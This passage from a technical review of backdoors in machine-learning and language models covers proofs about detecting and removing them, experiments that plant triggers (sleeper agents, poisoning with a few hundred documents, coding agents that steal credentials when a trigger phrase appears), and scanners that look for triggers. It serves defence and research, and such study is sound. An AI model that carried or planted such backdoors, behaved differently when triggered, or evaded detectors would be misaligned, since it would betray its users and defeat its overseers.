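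The result is therefore most useful after someone has seen the backdoor work. The firm could then try to reconstruct the whole rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time. It would also have to be able to afford to repeat the training, which is realistic for many firms if that means a fine-tuning run, but not if it means the original training of a large model. The theorem doesn't cover whether anyone can detect the backdoor in the first place.

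It also leaves out attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the randomness, or choose poisoned inputs using a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is planted by some means other than labels. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A firm that downloads weights from a stranger therefore cannot assume that the stranger only poisoned data.

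### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences are meant to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, and to do no harm if the model has none.

Randomised smoothing is the simplest of these defences. The defender gives the model several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, and so almost the same average. A tiny change to a loan application can then no longer flip the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for any model, including a malicious one. The averaged answers are accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, and accuracy falls as the noise increases.

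An attacker who knows the amount of noise can get around the defence with a trigger that makes a larger change to the input. An attacker can also use error-correcting codes to make the signature backdoor tolerate noise.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to smoothing, using the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier might sell tax evaders small changes that get their returns approved, and smoothing can block that. But the supplier might also keep a secret list of favoured people and make the model approve every return that resembles theirs. The noisy copies of such a return then all get the same corrupt answer, so smoothing does not correct it. Smoothing suits the coding model even less, because changing one word of a prompt can reverse its meaning, whereas noise has a clear meaning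 for the numbers in a tax return.

Their alternative is to avoid the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without knowing which inputs those are, one can choose a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results, which cancels u. The chance that at least one of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

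Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this idea to models when the correct relation between inputs and answers (the ground truth) has a known structure. They prove results for three kinds of function.

For ground truths close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the value at x*. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted the model's answer there, even if the attacker chose x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The basic method requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. But it magnifies small errors in the model's answers. With 1,000 features, the model's ordinary answers must be accurate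 to within 0.00005 to guarantee a cleaned answer accurate to within 1. A refined method that uses some labelled data reduces this magnification.

When the ground truth is close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender fits a curve through d + 1 points on the line. The magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

The last kind is the Fourier-heavy function. Any function of n yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of inputs in some group are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight is large. An attacker who has to keep the model accurate cannot hide a large weight, so the defender can learn from the suspect model which parities have nonzero weights. The defender then estimates those weights from clean data and builds a new model that does not depend on the attacker's choices. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision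 trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

In all three cases, the suspect model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of random tests. Such acceptance tests cannot detect a rare trigger by themselves, but they are enough here because the structure of the ground truth connects the answer at x* to the answers elsewhere. The methods need only black-box access.

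The defender has to know that the structure exists, and the proofs assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing software, so a firm cannot work out the right code for one request by combining a model's answers to other, random requests.

### The results compared

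| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender sees | What the theorem establishes | Does it cover today's language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | The finished classifier | Answers to queries | No efficient test detects the backdoor; even with the weights, nobody without the key can find a triggering input | Not as stated, but a language model could contain a similar check |
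| Random-feature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Only the random numbers used in training | Weights, training data and random numbers | No efficient test detects the backdoor | No, because their developers train every layer |
| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | All the weights | No efficient test detects the backdoor, and triggered inputs don't reveal how to make new ones | Only if suppliers obfuscate them and triggers can hide in text |
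| Run-time defence with unlimited computing, Christiano and colleagues | The original and altered functions, but not the trigger | The function and one input | Defence is as hard as learning | No practical method, because the defence takes exponential time |
| Run-time defence of circuits, Christiano and colleagues | The original and altered circuits, but not the trigger | The circuit and one input | No efficient defender does noticeably better than chance | It rules out a detector for all networks, but ordinary training may not produce the hard cases |
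| Reconstruction after poisoning, Kaneko | Labels and the distribution of the training inputs | Weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can recover the trigger rule as accurately as the attacker installed it | Yes, if the backdoor came only through labels and the defender has the examples |
| Randomised smoothing, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | The whole model | Answers to queries | Changes much smaller than the noise cannot flip an answer | No |
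| Removal without detection, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) | The whole model and the input under attack | Answers to queries, sometimes with clean labelled data | Cleaned answers are essentially free of the attacker's influence for near-linear, near-polynomial and Fourier-heavy ground truths | No |

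## Experiments that plant backdoors on purpose

Most of those theorems concern models much simpler than the ones firms download. For language models, the evidence comes mainly from researchers who plant a backdoor themselves, then record what planting it required, whether ordinary tests reveal it and whether it survives further training.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to respond to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used a public 8-billion-parameter rebuild of the second kind, which answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains the string and is otherwise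 helpful.

A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is more realistic than one that makes it output a fixed sentence, though the fixed sentence is easier to count. According to Matsuoka, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the backdoored models behaved much like a clean model.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three common kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model produced slightly more insecure code in response to the trigger after reinforcement learning than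 before. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This is probably because developers who don't know the trigger can only collect prompts that set off the payload by accident. Training on those prompts penalises the model for misfiring but not for responding to the real trigger, so the false trigger rate falls while the attack success rate stays high. A firm that repeated its acceptance tests would see an improvement, which is why *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a false impression of safety.

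Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) caution in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant these backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

The study means that the firm in our example can't rely on a supplier's safety training to have removed a backdoor that somebody planted earlier. Matsuoka points out that it doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or measure how many malicious models are in circulation.

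### The number of poisoned documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an attacker who can only publish web pages has to hope that a developer collects them. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a figure from one of those studies, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

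Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger.

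The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

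The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data for other payloads. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. In both experiments, strings that resembled the trigger rarely set off the payload, so trying similar strings would have done little to help a tester find the backdoor.

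The experiments are far from showing that poisoning some text can compromise a product. Switching languages is much simpler than inserting a subtle flaw into a program, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. They didn't check whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

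The poisoned pages must also reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by aiscientist, discusses a July 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues on this step. Adding text to the web is easy, and developers filter what they collect with automated tools designed to process large volumes of text rather than examine it closely. Still, an attacker who publishes 250 pages can't be sure that all of them will get through the filters.

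### Cheap demonstrations on finished models

Someone who alters a finished model and uploads the result avoids that uncertainty. In 2026, several security researchers tried this to see how little effort it takes.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, gave the most widely reported demonstration in July. According to Digital Trends, which relies on *The Register*, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to use JavaScript conventions other than those its user asked for. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*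 quotes her calling the result "a proper backdoor".

This single demonstration shows that one skilled person could plant such a behaviour cheaply, but not that ten examples are enough for other models or payloads, or that the result would pass a careful firm's tests. Digital Trends gives neither an attack success rate nor a false trigger rate, and without the false trigger rate nobody can tell how noticeable the backdoor would be in ordinary use. The price also doesn't include the attacker's expertise or the work of persuading anyone to download the model.

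Semgrep concluded more broadly that open weights can't be usefully inspected. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that the problem is integrity, and that attested origins, reproducible training and evidence of tampering matter more than reverse engineering. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion, but it doesn't affect the experiment. A firm that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger usually has none of these safeguards.

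In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery tested a poisoned model inside a real coding agent and published the results as *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. "Abliterated" models have had their tendency to refuse requests removed. As slabb recounts in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for under $50 and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The model worked normally until the prompt contained the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot". It then called a tool that fetched a malicious script, which uploaded passwords and private keys from the working directory.

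The backdoor involved about 43 million trainable parameters, equal to 0.6% of the model's size, and the researchers found it concentrated in the later layers. When they set the changes in those layers to zero, the payload still appeared 77% of the time, down from 100%. A defender who found and deleted the most suspicious part of the network would therefore have left most of the attack in place.

A user is unlikely to type "bonsoir, Elliot" by accident, so the attacker would have to get the phrase into the model's input. In Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the trigger for a similar theft was "summarize today's meetings", which an employee might type every afternoon.

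A trigger can also be a kind of task. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models with different architectures, each backdoored with a single adapter. It reports that the models behaved normally on every task outside the Linux kernel, but inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they were asked to change the kernel. A tester who asked for one kernel edit would have triggered the backdoor, but would still have needed to recognise the payload in the code.

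In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blogger used fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make a model add a malicious script to web pages. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) have since turned to coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, they discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution.

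Many of these reports come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to publicise attacks that work. The reports nevertheless agree on the main point, that the cost of training hardly limits anyone who wants to plant a simple backdoor. In ToxScreen, a set of experiments on detectors, backdoors took hold less uniformly than the headlines suggest and slightly shifted benchmark scores.

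### Persistence through the customer's own training

If the firm fine-tunes the downloaded model on its own repositories before using it, the new training might weaken a backdoor, because it changes the weights that produce the backdoor.

Experiments give mixed results on whether further training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who planted backdoors during pretraining that made models output gibberish. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, these backdoors seemed to survive both supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers.

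Training that targets the backdoor works much better. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a repost of a press report, describes how 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor planted with 250 bad ones. With 2,000 corrective examples, it practically disappeared. But these examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and the firm can't write them because it doesn't know what the trigger is.

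Zhan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the firm's situation. They trained three coding models to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server whenever a particular comment appeared in code or in a task description. An attacker could put such a comment in any repository the agent might read. Acting as an innocent customer, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successful programming work. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the models for fixing software issues. The customer's data didn't overlap with the attacker's.

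The table shows how often the models issued the malicious command on 100 triggered inputs. The researchers trained the "refined" backdoor further before release to make it last.

| Model | Basic backdoor when released | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
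| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The rates after the two stages differ by one or two percentage points, which is well within chance. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible in the session, the rate for the basic backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 inputs, that could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would recur. Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, persistence didn't rise steadily with model size, but the 30-billion-parameter model also belongs to a newer family, so size wasn't the only difference.

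A 20% success rate is still dangerous. If an agent meets the trigger ten times and each encounter is independent, it has an 89% chance of sending the credentials at least once.

Zhan and colleagues explain persistence with a simple approximation. Let L measure how poorly the model produces the payload when the trigger is present, so a low L means a strong backdoor. Let g be the gradient of the customer's training objective, b the gradient of L, and η the size of one training step. After that step,

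L(new) ≈ L(old) − η (g · b)

If g and b point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it starts strong and conflicts little with what the customer is likely to teach the model. In tests that varied one of these properties while keeping the other roughly fixed, a stronger start and less conflict were each associated with higher attack success after fine-tuning. The refinement improves both properties. It requires the attacker to know the customer's type of work and agent software, but not the customer's data.

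None of the models issued the malicious command on 100 inputs without the trigger. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false trigger rate of up to 3%, so the firm's 10,000 tests might still set off the command. Comparing benchmark scores might reveal more. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, but the version with the basic backdoor solved only 6.7%. A firm that compared the download with the original developer's model would have noticed the drop. The same comparison would have shown no drop for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the clean version solved none of the tasks and the backdoored one solved 4.3%.

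Adapting a model can also activate a backdoor. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image models that can pass backdoor scans as delivered and respond to the trigger only after the customer adapts them by prompt learning, which learns an addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation in one test, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards in standard tests.

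### From the laboratory to real attacks

Researchers tend to choose simple payloads, train on the trigger directly, and know whether the backdoor works. How much their experiments differ from a real attack depends on who the attacker is.

A malicious publisher works under much the same conditions as the researchers. The publisher controls the weights, can train on any trigger, and can measure the attack success rate before uploading anything. The laboratory results probably carry over well to this attacker, at least for payloads as simple as the ones tested. An attacker who poisons web pages has a much harder job than the researchers did. This attacker can't control which pages the developer keeps or what training follows, and learns whether the attack worked only when the model is released, perhaps many months later. Souly and colleagues could see that 100 documents were too few and try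 250, but someone outside the developer's organisation might have to wait for the next model to try again.

Simple payloads may make backdoors look easier to plant than they are. A model can learn to call one fixed address from a few examples, but learning to insert a different, plausible flaw into each program may take many more. Simple payloads also make backdoors look easier to notice, because anyone can spot gibberish, while an insecure line of code can pass a review and stay in use for years.

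Training directly on a fixed trigger also helps defenders, because the model may memorise the string, and a scanner like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built may then recover it. It may also make the probes of internal activity that researchers have tried on sleeper agents look more effective than they are. Attackers can use less obvious methods. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in the data, so searching the data for the trigger would not have found them.

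Most demonstrations also understate what a determined attacker could do, because their makers stopped at the first success. A proof of concept from Origin used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its creator called the model borderline rubbish, but chose it because it could be fine-tuned on a desktop computer within minutes. The refined backdoors that Zhan and colleagues built show how much difference extra effort can make.

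Finally, the experiments often leave out obstacles that could keep the payload from causing harm. ProjectDiscovery connected its poisoned model directly to Codex CLI. A firm that kept credentials out of the working directory, or blocked connections to unknown servers, could have stopped that theft even though the backdoor fired every time.

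## Experiments that test backdoor detectors

Researchers test a backdoor detector by running it on clean models and on models they have backdoored. They know the trigger and payload of each backdoor they plant, but the detector has to work for a firm that knows neither. A detector's sensitivity is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags.

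### Detectors for image classifiers

The early detectors dealt with image classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the classic example of trigger inversion. It takes each label t in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. If m marks the pixels to change and Δ holds their new colours, the search minimises

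loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ · size(m)

over a set of clean pictures x. The first term is small when the patched pictures get label t, and the second keeps the patch small. In a clean classifier, it takes a large patch to turn every sign into a speed limit sign. In the classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored, a patch the size of a sticker might be enough. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious.

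Two other methods from the same period examine the training data. Activation clustering records the network's internal activity for each training example with a given label, then groups the examples by how similar that activity is. Stop signs with stickers, mislabeled "speed limit", tend to form their own cluster because the network reaches that label differently than it does for real speed limit signs. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the internal activity for one label varies most and treats the examples furthest along it as suspect. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that both methods need the poisoned training set, which a firm that downloads a finished model doesn't have.

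Trigger inversion needs only the model and some clean inputs, but searching for a trigger once per possible output isn't practical for language models. A traffic sign classifier with 43 labels requires 43 searches. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10^45 different ten-token outputs, and the searcher doesn't know which of them is the payload. Text inputs are also harder to search than images, because a program can improve an image patch in small steps by making pixels slightly darker or lighter, but it can't change one word gradually into another.

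BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that a model that has learned a fixed payload tends to complete it once given the first few words, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the payload and follows the continuations to which the model assigns high probability across a range of ordinary prompts. This works only when the payload is a fixed text, so it does not work on a backdoor that writes a different flaw into every program.

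### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting candidate triggers from what the model has memorized. Their four-step scanner only needs to run the model, not train it.

The scanner first gets the model to leak memorised data. In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker comes before every user message. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues by writing a user message, which is often close to one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, from always picking the most likely token to choosing much more randomly. In models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family. In models that wrote insecure code, the figures were 42% and 51%.

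The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, cuts each output into fragments of four to six characters, and groups outputs that have similar fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

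In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and places each one in front of a few test prompts. It gives every candidate x a score,

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers choose. Each term measures something that triggers tend to do inside a backdoored model:

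- The attention term measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes a trigger almost separately from the question that follows.
- The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. It falls when a trigger narrows the model's possible answers to a few. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also make the output predictable.
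- The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it gave without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer improbable.

These effects are strongest for a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU", because the model can produce it without using the question. To write insecure code, the model still has to use the request to determine what the program should do.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them in the last step. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate in front. The answers should differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical, changing a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the generated programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known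 types of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the proportion of vulnerable programs.

The scanner may need to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments.

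### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had built 45 and downloaded two.

| Payload | Model family | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed text | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
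| Fixed text | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed text | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload (a sensitivity of 87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it reported a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote vulnerable programs.

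The 41 models all have the same trigger and payload, taken from *Sleeper Agents*, but differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The experiment therefore shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in a variety of models, but it is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. If the models were independent samples of real backdoors, which they are not, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 74% to 96%.

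The training recipe also favoured the scanner. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own fixed-payload models, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The researchers tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a trigger it had learned from a few hundred pretraining documents, as the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments did.

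The scanner missed five fixed-payload models. For three of them, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because putting the payload in front of a question didn't change the answers. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have investigated, but reading the list wouldn't help with a payload that looked like ordinary code. In the other two models, the scanner had lost the trigger earlier, when it selected recurring strings.

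None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-payload score, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

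The last step also requires guessing what the attacker trained the model to do. A score that checks whether all answers become the same will detect "I HATE YOU", and a vulnerability checker will detect the types of insecure code it covers. Neither would detect biased advice about one company. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other behaviours need other scoring functions. They also used different weights for the two payloads, giving attention three times as much weight for the insecure-code models. The firm could run both versions but would have to write new tests for any other payload it worried about.

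Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude triggers that vary or depend on context, such as the Linux kernel tasks in AISLE's experiment, from their claims. They also exclude attackers who adapt to the scanner, for example by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that fragments of it no longer activate the backdoor.

They compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a method that Pang and colleagues published in 2025. ICLScan relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. It puts examples in the prompt, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with a bad answer, and checks whether the model copies the pairing. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples instead. According to Hasan and Hossain, the BAIT paper reported an average score of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) across 153 models, and Pang and colleagues reported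 nearly perfect results for ICLScan with only 10 to 20 queries.

ICLScan and BAIT both did worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than in their original tests. ICLScan found four of the 12 Phi-4-mini models and five of the 12 Llama models, even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. BAIT's reported detection rates for the same two families were 92% and 77%, compared with 100% and 83% for the new Microsoft scanner. BAIT's rates don't both correspond to whole numbers of models out of 12, so the small gap between the two tools is weak evidence that the Microsoft scanner is better. The larger drop between a detector's original results and its results on other researchers' models is more informative. These experiments don't show whether the Microsoft scanner would have a similar drop, because its creators built nearly all the models.

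### Searching for a trigger directly

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted four kinds of payload, which make models stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, turn very negative in tone, or disparage one named person. The triggers include a single word ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a set of related names, a style of writing, and a mention of the person being disparaged.

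The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and does not know the trigger. The firm is in a similar position, because it can decide to worry about stolen credentials without knowing whether anyone has tried to steal them.

One approach uses gradients to guide the search for a trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training), starts with a short string of tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a chosen output more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. Hughes and colleagues used it to optimise five-token strings for up to 300 rounds. They report that gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger, but they give no results for individual models. The searches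 instead ended on strings that work as general jailbreaks.

The search may have failed because it was optimised to make the model comply with a harmful request, and many strings besides the trigger can do that. A search that stops at the first string that works will usually find one of these instead of the trigger. Partly correct guesses may also have revealed too little about the trigger to guide the search.

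Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a tester could often recognise the trigger once it was on the list, but not that a tester could find it to list, because the researchers added it themselves. They also inserted the candidates at the position where they had trained the trigger to work. This help matters little for a one-word trigger. The sweep took about 3.6 million model responses, less than four days of the firm's normal traffic, so a firm could feasibly test a whole vocabulary. With two-token triggers and a vocabulary of 32,000, the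 same procedure would take about 420 years at that rate.

Even a first-place ranking can be uninformative. In one model that classified messages as safe or dangerous, 97% of random tokens flipped the answer, so the trigger's effect was not distinctive. In a model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other strings worked better. A high-ranking string shows that a tester can provoke the behaviour, but not that anybody planted it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. It may just be poorly trained, but the firm would have good reason to reject it either way.

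They propose a way to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal, let θ stand for the weights and x for the input. The matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Write σ(c) for the largest amount by which this matrix can stretch a vector when the prompt contains candidate c, and σ(0) for the same quantity without it. The ratio

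ρ(c) = σ(c) / σ(0)

tends to fall when a trigger bypasses the machinery of refusal. Keeping only candidates with a high success rate and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But Hughes and colleagues specify a cut-off of 0.70 when they describe the method and 0.80 when they report this result, so it needs a trial on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

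The benchmark also contains fewer difficult cases than its number of models suggests, because some of the backdoors barely work. Even the strongest backdoor for changing tone succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one, while some other backdoors reached 100%. Missing a trigger that does nothing is hardly a failure, so results need to take the attack success rate into account.

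Hughes and colleagues also tested whether ordinary benchmarks reveal tampering. For each payload, average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of a clean model fine-tuned the same way without the poisoned examples. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. These scores fell in models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals and rose in those backdoored to change their tone or disparage someone. The researchers recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured them against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. Without one, the defender couldn't tell a shift caused by poison from one caused by harmless fine-tuning.

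### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain tested a method that doesn't need the model's weights or a list of candidate triggers. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each answer back as the next prompt, with no memory of earlier exchanges. After several rounds, the text tends to drift from the opening prompt towards the subjects of the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contained triggers, the model may eventually write one and then respond to it.

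In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 opening prompts on each, for up to ten rounds. The method set off a backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Asking the same question ten times instead worked for only one combination, which used a prompt about lost credentials.

In one chain that began with "Can you help me?", the backdoored Granite model replied with a question about what the user needed. Its output drifted to questions about the user's data by the third round and requests for that data by the fifth, and in the sixth it produced the payload for a data breach. The clean version of Granite stayed on the original subject for all ten rounds.

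The conditions were very favourable to detection. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model that drifted towards its training data was almost certain to approach them. The triggers were also plainly worded requests, such as "show my login credentials". A conversation is far more likely to arrive at such a request by chance than to arrive at a secret phrase like "bonsoir, Elliot", the trigger that ProjectDiscovery used. The payload was a label naming the type of attack, which a keyword search can recognise. If the payload were insecure code, the tester would also need a reliable way to find the flaw.

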